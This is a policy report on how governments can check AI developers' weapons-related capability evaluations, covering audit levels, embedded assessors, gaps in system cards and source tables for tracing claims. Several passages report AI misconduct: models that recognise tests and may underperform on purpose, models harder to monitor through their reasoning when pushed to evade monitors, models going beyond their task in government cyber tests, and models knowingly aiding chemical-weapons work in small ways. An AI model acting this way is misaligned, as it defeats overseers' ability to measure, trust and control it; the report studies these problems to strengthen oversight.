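| 4: very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records across all computing; inspections at short notice | Hardware checks; several audit teams that share no dependencies; rewards for whistleblowers | The company kept to agreed limits on training for dangerous capabilities, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Entirely new ways of cheating; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography | Several million dollars a year |

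Brundage and colleagues stress that the cost figures are loose estimates. Based on those figures, Canada's AI Safety Institute, which has C$10 million a year for all its work, could probably pay for only a handful of level 2 audits.

At level 1, the auditors mostly take the company's statements at face value. They can find a dangerous capability that shows up under standard tests, but they would probably not notice that the company had kept a second, more capable model from them. At level 2, they rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves, so they can catch carelessness and cherry-picked results. They still assume that the company isn't actively deceiving them. Level 3 should catch most concealment, but Brundage and colleagues concede that a very sceptical party would not rely on it when the stakes are very high. Only level 4 is meant to withstand a company with ample resources and a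 determination to cheat.

Level 4 is modeled on the verification of arms control treaties, and Brundage and colleagues suggest that checks on a US–China agreement about AI safety might require it. In January 2026 they judged level 4 infeasible, but thought it might be ready in late 2027 if significant investment began soon. Until then, no available audit will fully convince a government that suspects a rival state of helping its companies hide something.

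Each of the six grades describes how someone checked one result, while each of the four levels describes a whole audit, including its length and how much of the company it covered. The grades and levels correspond roughly as follows.

| Grade | What the state does | Where it fits in the AI Assurance Levels |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Restates the result | Below level 1 |
| 1 | Reads the developer's documents critically | Part of level 1, but not enough for it |
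| 2 | Re-analyses the raw data | Level 2, where auditors see samples of the logs |
| 3 | Re-runs the developer's test | Level 2, where auditors repeat a sample of the company's tests |
| 4 | Runs its own test | Level 1 |
| 5 | Runs its own test with deep access | Level 1 if testers can only switch off the filters; level 2 if they can remove every safeguard and see the model's inner workings |

Running one's own test fits level 1 while repeating the developer's test fits level 2, probably because a government can put its own questions to any model it can reach but needs the company's files to repeat the company's test. Levels 3 and 4 have no matching grade, because no single test can show that a company has no hidden models. A state that reports a grade 5 check has therefore done a lot to establish what one model can do, but it may know very little about the rest of the company.

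### Three hard cases

If a developer pays a laboratory to repeat the yeast trial, the work is grade 3, or grade 4 if the laboratory designs a new trial. Payment alone doesn't disqualify the work, since companies also pay their financial auditors. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) includes confirming safety claims and adding independence of method among the purposes of outside assessments. A laboratory that sets its own method, earns the same fee whatever it finds and can publish without permission has made an independent check, and the national assessment should mention the fee. But if the laboratory's findings are published only as a paragraph in the system card, the developer has chosen what to report, and the findings count as a developer-supplied evaluation regardless of the laboratory's quality.

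In the second case, officials visit the developer and run the developer's own test on its servers. This is grade 3, and it counts as an independent check of the score but not of the risk, because the developer chose the test. The developer also controls the machines, so the officials could be testing a weaker version of the model than the one on sale. Auditors at level 2 would guard against this by computing a statistical signature for the model they tested and comparing it with the version customers use. Without a similar safeguard, officials can say only that they reproduced the score on the model the developer gave them.

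The third case is a test that the government designs and the developer runs. This is a natural compromise if the questions draw on classified knowledge and the company won't let an unfiltered model off its servers. If the company sends back only a score, the government doesn't know how hard the company tried to get the model to perform well or how many runs it discarded, so the result is still a restated claim. If the company hands over a transcript of every run and officials grade the answers, the work is closer to grade 2. Either way, the company has seen the questions and could prepare its next model for them.

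The third case may have a technical solution. Anthropic and AISI have tried software that runs a test inside a sealed area of a chip, which protects each side's material from the other. As of January 2026, they had used it only on small systems not in commercial use, according to Brundage and colleagues.

### The assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In autumn 2026 two leading developers began letting outside assessors work inside their companies. Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had started to give METR "employee-like access". Anthropic wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate. Six METR employees have company equipment and desks in Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent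 chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions.

METR's first assessment under this kind of access showed how much a company can remove even without a veto. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the assessors could freely share their highest-level conclusions about risk. But Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help rival developers. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them, which few outside checkers of a system card could do, but the public still has to trust METR's judgement.

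METR's companion review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. This is good evidence that the arrangement allows a reviewer to disagree with the developer.

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four assessors. The terms are clearest for two of the agreements, which the table compares with METR's first assessment at Anthropic.

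| Assessor | Subject | Size and length | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | How far AI is speeding up the company's research | About two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks | Company could redact any non-public information |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models secretly work against their developers | Six people for four months | Company may request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
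| Transluce at OpenAI | How well the company's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks from early December | Company may request redactions; no results on models used only inside the company |

Some of OpenAI's terms limit what the assessors can find out. Under the agreement described in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI approves individual staff members and decides any request for more access. Transluce takes no payment, will publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, and will give its full report to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It states that its access is not "employee-like".

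Apollo Research can include statements by OpenAI employees in its published reports only if OpenAI formally confirms them or Apollo can establish them independently, according to the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). If OpenAI declines to confirm a statement, Apollo can say so. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo calls this right to explain its own limits an essential part of the deal.

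Critics think the OpenAI arrangement falls well short of what the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four assessors seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. Access to employees matters because they can point out problems that an outsider wouldn't think to look for. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time.

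The four assessors also differ in how independent they are. OpenAI expects its own researchers to be the main audience for the work of Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. Goodfire will publish some findings, but on these terms its main job is to help OpenAI improve its models. METR, by contrast, will set its own priorities within a training run that OpenAI has agreed to give it access to.

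METR's work at Anthropic and Apollo's work at OpenAI are closest to level 2 in length and access, but neither is yet a check of a weapons result. METR's published work at Anthropic concerns the pace of AI research, and OpenAI's first assessments concern whether models behave as intended and whether its safeguards would catch them if they didn't. Whether a model behaves as intended has some bearing on weapons tests, because a model that underperforms on purpose could make a capability evaluation look reassuring. But a government can't cite any of these assessments to confirm a developer's figure for biological uplift. SecureBio, which Anthropic names as one of its other evaluators, is better placed to confirm such a figure because it has a test of virology skills. Before relying on its work, a government would need to know what SecureBio tested, on which version of the model, and whether Anthropic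 could stop it from publishing its findings.

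## How far can developers' own weapons evaluations be relied on?

A developer's weapons evaluation is usually good evidence that a model has a capability, but much weaker evidence that it lacks one. A company has little reason to invent a score showing that its model beats virologists at troubleshooting experiments. But a finding that the model falls short of a danger threshold depends on details that a one-line national finding can't include: which threat the company tested, which version of the model it used, how hard it tried to draw out the model's capabilities, whom it compared the model with, who graded the answers and where it set the threshold.

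### The trial behind Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's 2025 trial of Claude Opus 4, though dated, shows the combined effect of these choices. Two small groups had up to two days to draft plans for acquiring a biological weapon. The group with the model scored 63% on average, and the group with only the internet scored 25%.

A developer's choice of which threats to test is the hardest for outsiders to see, because untested threats produce no results. In its May 2025 report on the model's safeguards, Anthropic wrote that it had focused on certain routes to a weapon and thought the others less likely, though it was uncertain about that ranking. It later explained that biological weapons had been a major initial focus because of their potential consequences. A national finding about "chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons" that draws on such tests may therefore rest mostly on evidence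 about biological weapons.

The trial also tested planning, not laboratory work. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*, point out that a written exercise can't measure the manual skill people acquire only by doing experiments. Such an exercise also covers the difficulty of getting into a well-equipped laboratory only marginally at best. These gaps could make the trial overstate the danger, but its two-day limit could have the opposite effect, since a determined group might work with a model for months.

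Anthropic didn't publish the rubric for scoring the plans. Without it, a reader can't tell whether a plan that scored 63% would nearly work or covers most of the topics but gets the decisive step wrong.

Anthropic's card put the threshold for "significant additional risk" at five times the internet group's performance. Ho and Berg noticed that five times the group's 25% score is 125%. If scores stop at 100%, no model could have reached the threshold, however dangerous it was. The card didn't give the range of possible scores, so readers couldn't tell whether the threshold was reachable.

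The problem affects any ratio. When scores stop at 100%, the largest possible ratio is 100 divided by the baseline, as the table shows.

| Score with internet only | Score needed for "five times" | Largest possible ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10% | 50 |
| 10% | 50% | 10 |
| 20% | 100% | 5 |
| 25% | 125% (out of reach) | 4 |
| 50% | 250% (out of reach) | 2 |

"Five times" can mean going from almost certain failure to probable failure, or from 20% to a perfect score. A result of "less than five times" may be meaningless. The developer also influences the baseline when it recruits the comparison group. People who are good at searching the web will raise the baseline, which shrinks the ratio without any change in the model.

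Small groups also make the ratio unstable. If one of the eight people in the internet group had written a plan that scored 80% instead of 24%, the group's average would have risen from 25% to 32%, and the ratio would have fallen from 2.5 to 2.0.

Ho and Berg still thought Anthropic was largely justified in adding its stricter safeguards. The evidence that the model could help an amateur build a weapon was not strong, but the danger was plausible and the tests couldn't rule it out. Although a weak trial can support a precaution, this one would have been a poor basis for telling a government that the model was safe.

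### What developers leave out of their reports

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a standard for what a developer should publish about its chemical and biological tests. They consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. The standard has 28 criteria in six groups.

| Group | What the developer should report |
|---|---|
| Threat | The danger the test concerns, which results would confirm or exclude it, and a sample question |
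| Test and grading | The number and type of questions, how the graders worked and how well they agreed |
| Elicitation | The exact model version, the safeguards switched on, and the techniques for getting its best performance |
| Model's performance | Typical or best scores, their uncertainty, and results under other conditions |
| Comparison | Who the human participants were and how they scored, or another point of comparison |
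| Interpretation | The conclusion, what would have changed it, expected progress, the time allowed for review, and any disagreements |

If a detail is too dangerous to publish, McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the developer show it to an independent body, such as a government institute, and print that body's statement in the report. The standard measures how well a developer describes its tests, so a developer could score highly with a bad test. Its first version covers only benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks, and not uplift trials like the one for Claude Opus 4.

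Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), who helped develop STREAM, then applied it to reports from spring 2025 in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* They deliberately picked reports that were among the most detailed available. The table shows the best-documented evaluation in each report. The totals differ because some criteria apply only to certain kinds of test.

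| Report | Criteria at least partly met by its best-documented evaluation |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, o3 | 11 of 20 |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | 11 of 23 |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 of 19 |

A company that copied the best practice of all three would have done better, fully meeting eight of the 23 criteria in the combined count and partly meeting another eight. No report met the remaining seven. Reed and colleagues found no sample questions, no full account of elicitation, and no concrete statement of which results would have changed the company's conclusion. The last gap is the most serious for a government, because without that statement an official can't judge how close a model came to a worse verdict.

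Google's report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models but not with human experts, so readers learned only that the new model was better than the old ones. When Reed and colleagues added experts' scores, the model was ahead of the experts on three tests and plausibly level with them on the other three. The experts had taken a harder version of one of the six tests, so that comparison somewhat overstates how well the model did relative to them.

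The study was small, and Reed and colleagues warn that other readers could score some criteria differently. Their impression was that reports were becoming more detailed.

### The reports of late 2026

Anthropic's reports have become longer. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, runs to more than 200 pages. Anthropic says in it that it ran most of the evaluations in-house. It also includes the scale its experts used to rate the model and the score at which it would consider each automated result notable.

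Mythos 5.1 passed most of those marks. It scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, where the mark was 0.80. On the Virology Capabilities Test, SecureBio's test of practical virology skills, it scored 0.58 against an expert average of 0.221. It fell short on a test of evading DNA manufacturers' checks on orders, but Anthropic doubts that this test reflects real danger and plans to drop it.

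High scores of this kind are no longer very informative, because Anthropic already treats its leading models as able to help people with basic technical training make known weapons. It is less clear whether a model could replace one of the few specialists needed to develop a new weapon, and the answer depends heavily on the opinions of a small number of experts. Of the three chemistry experts who rated Mythos 5.1, two found it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, which is 3 on Anthropic's scale of 0 to 4, and the third gave it 0. The median rating is 3 and the mean is 2, so an official who reported only one of these figures would give a rather different impression depending on which they chose.

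In the same card's summary of the weapons results, Anthropic wrote that it had run all the evaluations on the final version of Mythos 5.1. Two pages later, it explained that the human-run exercises and several automated scores came from an earlier version without safeguards, because the final one tended to refuse. Anthropic considers the earlier version representative, but an official who copied the summary would attribute some of the results to the wrong version.

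It is just as easy to miss limits on elicitation, the effort to draw out what a model can do. In a test of designing RNA sequences, Anthropic compared the model with 57 skilled people. It allowed the model one million tokens, the units in which models process text. That many tokens would cost a customer about $50, and a state-backed team could spend far more.

A minor update to a test can change which of two models scores higher. Claude Opus 5 beat Mythos 5 by 0.59 to 0.56 on the old version of the Virology Capabilities Test, but Mythos 5 led by 0.59 to 0.55 on the updated version. Anthropic doesn't regard these differences as meaningful, which is reasonable, but a ministry that ranked models by their scores would have reversed its ranking after the update.

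Developers can also change the threshold. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) updated the one for novel chemical and biological weapons. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a model used to cross the threshold if it could "significantly help", but now it must be able to "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. Mowshowitz objected in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the new wording excludes other ways a model could contribute to a novel weapon.

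In June, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5 put the model below the threshold for novel weapons, but described the judgement as much less clear than for earlier models. Anthropic thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Whether such a model is "below the threshold" depends largely on which of the two phrases the company uses to define it. A national assessment that repeats the verdict without the definition leaves this out.

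In Anthropic's November card for Mythos 5.2, graders estimated that teams would have needed 15 working days to reproduce their work without the model, up from 8.4 days for Claude Opus 5.5. But no team's plan had yet scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed that the model was below the threshold for novel weapons, but asked what higher number would have put it above. Reed and colleagues had found that the reports of spring 2025 also left this unspecified.

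OpenAI's most important recent warning was in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, where it announced that internal tests from the previous few days, together with expert assessments, meant it could no longer rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in its coming Astra model. OpenAI (2026) then released GPT-6 Astra as its first model at that level. In its safety overview, OpenAI described Astra as significantly more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol against attempts to get round its safeguards. A government can learn from this comparison that protection has improved, but not how long the safeguards would hold up against a determined attacker.

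Both companies revise their cards after publication. Two days after releasing the June card, Anthropic corrected figures that had carried the wrong model's name in three sections on general capabilities. OpenAI updated some of its alignment evaluations for Astra, which test whether the model behaves as intended, and added the new results on 22 September. An official who cites a card therefore needs to record the version's date as well as the model's name.

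Safeguard results go out of date fastest, because a developer can change its filters without releasing a new model. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic changed the model's filters in August 2026 so that they blocked about 85% fewer biology requests. The aim was to stop blocking harmless work, and the filters still covered virology and toxicology. The change may well have been sensible, but safeguard results from July would no longer apply to the product on sale.

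### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. Researchers call this detection evaluation awareness. Anthropic reported signs that Mythos Preview had privately considered whether it was being tested in about 29% of transcripts from its main set of behaviour tests, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*.

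Government testers have the same difficulty. AISI gave Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7 opportunities to sabotage safety research, and neither did so spontaneously, but AISI could not rule out that the models behaved differently because they recognised the test.

Those were tests of conduct, and there is less published evidence about models' awareness of being tested in weapons evaluations. Such awareness would mainly cast doubt on low capability scores and high refusal rates, which are the reassuring results. A model can't answer hard virology questions correctly just because it has recognised a test, but it could answer worse than it is able to, or refuse more often than it would with a real user.

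When Anthropic monitored its internal use of Mythos 5.1, it found no cases of deliberate underperformance, but the version without safeguards occasionally refused or did badly on a small share of harmful or dual-use biology tasks. Anthropic believes this made no significant difference to its conclusions. However, in the August risk report it said one limit of its work on misbehaving models was that evaluation awareness might be more common than it believed.

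Developers often look for such problems in a model's written reasoning, but this is becoming less dependable. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor this way, mostly in tests that pushed the model to evade its monitors, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hid messages inside unrelated text, but concluded that auditors need methods that don't rely only on reading the reasoning.

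### What happened when others checked

Outsiders have checked developers' work often enough to show how it can go wrong, but too rarely to show how often it does. The table lists the main cases, with a dash where there is no developer's figure to compare with the outside one.

| Who checked what | Access | Developer's result | Outside result | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecureBio: OpenAI's o3 and o1 (2025) | Ran both models on its own test | 59% for each model | 44% for o3, 35% for o1 | Biology |
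| SecureBio: OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | Tested before release | – | Refused 66% of high-risk prompts | Biology safeguards |
| METR and other reviewers: OpenAI's gpt-oss (2025) | Read OpenAI's methods | Below OpenAI's "High" risk level | Comments on the method, no separate score | Biology and cyberattacks |
| AISI: Anthropic's Mythos Preview (2026) | Tested two versions | Too dangerous for general release | Clear advance, no verdict on well-defended targets | Cyberattacks |
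| US testing centre: DeepSeek's models (2025) | Downloaded the models | – | Best-protected model complied with 94% of malicious requests in a jailbreak test; US models 8% | Misuse in general |
| METR: Anthropic's pilot sabotage report (2025) | Public report and some private material | Very low risk | Agreed, but not with every argument | Not weapons |
| METR: Anthropic's risk report (February 2026) | Private passages and answers to questions | Very low risk from automated research | Report did not adequately support this | Mostly not weapons |
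| OpenAI and Anthropic: each other's models (2025) | Public models with some filters relaxed | – | Weaknesses on both sides | Mostly not weapons |

The comparison of o3 and o1 is the clearest weapons-related case. OpenAI used a version of the Virology Capabilities Test in which the model picks a single correct answer. Both models scored 59%, so this version showed no improvement from o1 to o3. On SecureBio's recommended version, which is harder because the model has to identify every correct answer, o3 was nine percentage points ahead. Reed and colleagues suspect that the easier version had reached its ceiling.

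OpenAI doesn't seem to have hidden anything. It disclosed the format it used, and SecureBio published its recommended method only after OpenAI's report. But a government that repeated "no improvement in virology" would have been wrong. The outside scores were lower than OpenAI's but more worrying, because they came from the harder version, on which expert virologists average about 22%.

SecureBio later tested GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards. According to its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the model refused 66% of the high-risk prompts and answered 99% of the harmless ones correctly, while the best models refuse more than 90% of the high-risk prompts. Those models reach their scores through both training and filters around the model. Before using the 66% figure, an official would have to ask whether all of OpenAI's filters were running during the test.

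In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download. To test it, OpenAI trained a version to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cyberattacks, and concluded that even this version stayed below its "High" level. METR and other outside experts commented on the method but didn't repeat the tests, so they couldn't confirm OpenAI's scores.

AISI's cyber tests of Mythos Preview partly supported Anthropic's warning but could not determine whether the model could attack well-defended systems (Quinn, *Is Mythos as Dangerous as Anthropic Claims?*). About a month after the launch, AISI tested a newer version. That version completed one simulated network in six of ten attempts and another, which no model had completed before, in three of ten (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). Government results can thus go out of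 date as quickly as developers' results when the company has a better version ready.

AISI's tests have also revealed conduct that a success rate would not show. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* (iTnews) reports that models including Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond their task in the summer of 2026, before AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. AISI's security monitoring flagged the activity, and the institute stopped the runs.

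The American tests of DeepSeek exposed weak safeguards, but there were few developer claims to compare the results with. When Ho and Berg looked at eight AI companies in June 2025, they found no published information about biological risk evaluations from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Mistral or xAI.

METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports are the best evidence on whether a company's conclusions follow from its own material. METR broadly accepted the conclusion of the 2025 pilot report on sabotage, which concerned models acting against their developers or users. But METR (2026) found the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report inadequately supported. METR was criticizing the argument, and the risk may still have been very low.

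A sabotage report can also contain evidence about weapons. In February 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 had knowingly supported work towards chemical weapons "in small ways" in some tests where they operated a computer. Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) reported that the company rated the overall risk from the models' own actions low but not negligible. An official who searched only the chapter on weapons could miss such a result.

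OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models in summer 2025. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were too willing to help with simulated misuse, including requests about biological weapons, while o3 did considerably better. OpenAI found that Claude models declined to answer many factual questions when unsure. A rival has good reason to look for faults and the skill to find them, but these tests measured the models' willingness to help, not their capability.

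### How much weight the record can bear

Only the comparison of o3 and o1 includes both a developer's and an outsider's results on versions of the same weapons-related test. The developer's version missed a real improvement, but one case can't establish an error rate. The checks in the table found a test that was too easy, a model version that was soon out of date, and a conclusion that went beyond the evidence, but none found that a company had invented a result.

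The absence of known fraud is only mildly reassuring. McCaslin and colleagues note that Merck obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years, and that Volkswagen manipulated the emissions tests of its diesel cars. Most of the AI checks also depended on the developer's cooperation. Companies that invite outsiders in are probably more confident in their work than companies that don't, so a fairly good record at Anthropic and OpenAI is very weak evidence about xAI or Alibaba.

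A developer has incentives both to understate its models' risks and to publicize them. Ho and Berg argue that a company may want to under-test or under-report biological risks, because a worrying result brings extra safeguards and delays. That makes an admission such as OpenAI's about Astra more believable than a reassurance would be. But a claim that a model is too dangerous to release also advertises how capable it is, so officials shouldn't assume that every alarming statement hurts the company.

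There are still good reasons to rely on developers. They have versions of their models without safeguards and from every earlier stage of training, and more computing power than any government institute. They also know which techniques get the best performance from their models. Anthropic ran ten biological risk evaluations on Claude Opus 4, while outside testers test less often and sometimes don't name the models they tested. A government that ignored developers' results would usually have less evidence, and most of it would be older.

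Developers also see how people use their products. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that it had blocked scientists who used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* (2026). Only the company can detect such attempts, although outside testers can measure whether a model would help with them.

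Because developers have this privileged view, outsiders learn of a failure when the company decides to tell them. The Next Web reported that from May 2025 until April 2026 Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors rate its models' answers. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms, and they generated some 133 million exchanges. To its credit, Anthropic disclosed the gap itself in August 2026. A government that repeated in late 2025 the claim that these filters covered the company's most capable models would have had no way of knowing that the claim was wrong for all of that traffic.

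## Can reviewers trace which claims were independently checked?

Reviewers can trace most claims if the state records where each one came from, but only a few if it doesn't. A precise number is fairly easy to trace. For example, the 83.1% on CyberGym in the UN panel's report appears among Anthropic's published results for Mythos. But a phrase like "moderate uplift" could summarise any of a dozen tests, and only the officials who wrote it know which one they meant. A review therefore needs a source table that lists, for each claim in an assessment, who tested it, on which model version, with what access and when. The state is best placed to fill it in, and the reviewer can then check the entries.

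### How to build a source table

The work begins with splitting each finding into single claims. Suppose an assessment contains the sentence "Available models give novices moderate uplift in biology, but safeguards block most misuse." It makes at least four claims:

- A model helped novices by a certain amount in some trial.
- The task in that trial was close enough to weapons work to matter.
- Filters stopped a certain share of harmful requests in some test.
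- The filters in use today work as well as the ones in the test.

A good rule is to split a statement wherever one part could be false while the rest is true, as with these four claims. Each claim should also have only one tester and one model version, so a sentence about "leading models" may need a row for each model.

The word "moderate" needs its own entry because it is a judgement that officials may have taken from the company. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) quotes the thresholds that developers were using at the time. OpenAI defined its "High" level for biology relative to the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind used a world without generative AI as its baseline. Anthropic referred to significant help for people with basic technical backgrounds and named no year or baseline. An official who writes that two companies' models "crossed the threshold"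 may therefore be reporting two quite different results.

For each claim, the table then records the original tester, the model version, the date, the tester's access, whether safeguards were on or off, who saw the raw data, and the grade of checking from 0 to 5. Officials should write "not known" for any entry they don't know. A row with four unknowns is useful to a reviewer because it probably means the state copied the claim from a document with little detail.

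Grading takes judgement, and the state has an interest in high grades. Reviewers could therefore grade a sample of the state's rows themselves, following the procedure Reed and colleagues used to score developers' reports. For most tests, two analysts scored each report separately and wrote down their reasons. All three authors then met to settle disagreements, taking a majority vote in the few cases where they couldn't agree. They sent the scores to the companies, which could object before publication. Reviewers could likewise send their grades to the state.

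### An invented example with 40 claims

Norland is an invented country with a small testing team. Its national assessment contains 40 claims about three invented models: X-2 and Z-5, which their developers keep on their own servers, and Y-1, which anyone can download. Norland's officials restated 26 claims from developers' reports and critically read the developers' documents for six more. They re-analysed raw data for three claims, re-ran the developer's test for two, and ran Norland's own tests for three.

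Five rows of the source table might look like this.

| Claim | Original tester | Model version | Date (2026) | Access | Safeguards | Who saw the raw data | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7. Novices with X-2 were 1.5 times as likely to grow a yeast culture | Company X | X-2, before release | March | Company's own | Off | Company X | 0 |
| 12. X-2's filters stop 96% of harmful biology requests | Company X | X-2 on sale; filter version not known | April | Company's own | On | Company X | 1 |
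| 19. X-2 beats specialists at explaining failed experiments | Company X | X-2, before release | March | Company's own; Norland received the transcripts | Off | Company X and Norland | 2 |
| 27. Z-5 finds 30% of the known flaws in a set of programs | Company Z | Z-5 on sale | May; Norland's re-run in July | Company Z's servers | Off | Company Z; Norland for the re-run | 3 |
| 34. Y-1 can't complete a simulated attack on a small office network | Norland | Y-1, downloaded 2 June | June | All model files | Off | Norland | 5 |

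Before anyone made the table, the assessment's summary read, "Norland has assessed the leading AI models and finds that they give novices moderate uplift in biology and limited help with cyberattacks." Most readers would take this to mean that Norland had tested the models.

Norland checked eight of the 40 claims, or 20%, against data or tests. Claims for which it only read documents (grade 1) are not counted in the eight. Suppose also that the eight include just one of the 15 biology claims, claim 19, and seven of the 25 claims about cyberattacks. An honest summary would read: "Norland checked 8 of the 40 claims in this assessment, and 7 of those concern cyberattacks. Norland has not checked the finding of moderate uplift in biology, which comes from one company's trial of a pre-release model."

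A minister can see from the new summary that Norland would learn more from funding a biology trial than from another cyber test, though the summary doesn't make the biology finding any less likely to be true.

The tally has two weaknesses. A state can improve it by splitting its own tests into many small claims and lumping the restated material into a few large ones. If Norland reported its three tests as twelve results, it would appear to have checked 17 of 49 claims, or 35%, without doing any more work. Reviewers should apply the splitting rule themselves to at least part of the assessment. The tally also counts all claims equally, although the whole biology conclusion depends on claim 7 and removing claim 34 would have little effect. Adding a column that lists the conclusions depending on each claim would solve this.

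### What breaks the trail

If a system card mentions that "external experts" probed a model but doesn't name them, the reviewer can't ask them what they did, who paid them or whether they agree with the company's summary.

Naming an organisation can still mislead readers about who ran a test. SecureBio created the Virology Capabilities Test, but Reed and colleagues found results on some variant of it in reports by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. OpenAI and Google had used an early variant with slightly different questions. If an official writes that a model "scored 59% on SecureBio's test", readers may think SecureBio ran it. The table has to name whoever ran the test and, if different, whoever wrote it.

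Confidential contracts hide the limits of outside checks from reviewers. Brundage and colleagues write that developers usually give outside assessors private information under custom contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. A reviewer might therefore know that an outside group tested X-2 but not that the contract excluded chemistry. Assessors can partly fix this by publishing what they asked for and what the company refused, as Transluce has promised to do at OpenAI.

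Classified results are harder to deal with. A government could list the tester, version, date and access for a secret test and leave out only the result. If the reviewer believes the entry, it would show that the state did more than copy a system card. But if nobody outside the government can inspect the test, a state that wants to look competent could enter tests it never ran. The reviewer should record such a grade as the state's own statement until someone with the right clearance has seen the evidence.

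Redactions do less damage if the company marks them. If a company removes two pages on elicitation without marking the gap, readers won't know that anything is missing, so they won't know what to ask for.

Even when everyone has done their work properly, a later update can mean that a check no longer applies to the current system. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, because companies keep changing their models and the software around them. They want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds and to lapse automatically when those conditions change. In the Norland table, claim 12 would lapse as soon as Company X changed its filters. Claim 34 would last longer, because Company X and Company Z can't alter a copy of Y-1 that Norland has already downloaded. Better tools could still make that copy more capable, however.

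### What disclosure laws give a reviewer

The EU has the most detailed rules. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) sets out how developers of the most advanced general-purpose AI models can meet their duties under the AI Act. Signatories promise to send the Commission's AI Office a "model report" for each such model. The report must include all test results relevant to the major risks, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and cyberattacks. It must also explain how the developer ran and scored each test, how it elicited the model's abilities, which versions are on sale, and what access its own testers and any outside testers had. An official could use the report to fill in almost every column of a source table.

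The report must contain at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and the AI Office can ask for more. Five samples are enough to show what a test looks like, but too few to check it. If the graders had wrongly scored 10% of the answers, five random samples would include at least one of those answers only 41% of the time, compared with 96% for thirty samples.

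The Code also requires qualified outside evaluators unless the model is no riskier than one that has already passed the full process, or the developer searched early and found nobody suitable. A developer relying on either exception must justify it in the model report. If it did use outside evaluators, it must explain its choice and attach any available reports, as far as confidentiality allows. The developer must update the report when its safety argument no longer holds, and at least every six months for its most capable models unless an exception applies. Each update includes a version number, a date and a list of changes, which would help a reviewer spot outdated results.

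Signing the code is voluntary. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the signatories include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral, and xAI signed the chapter on safety. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list. Companies that don't sign must still comply with the AI Act, but they can choose other ways to show that they comply.

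Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, objects that developers don't have to disclose certain choices as decisions, such as what counts as a conclusive test or when to stop testing. The objection is stronger for the public than for the AI Office, because signatories have to keep track of the key decisions in their risk assessments and show them to the Office on request, though the Office has to know what to ask for.

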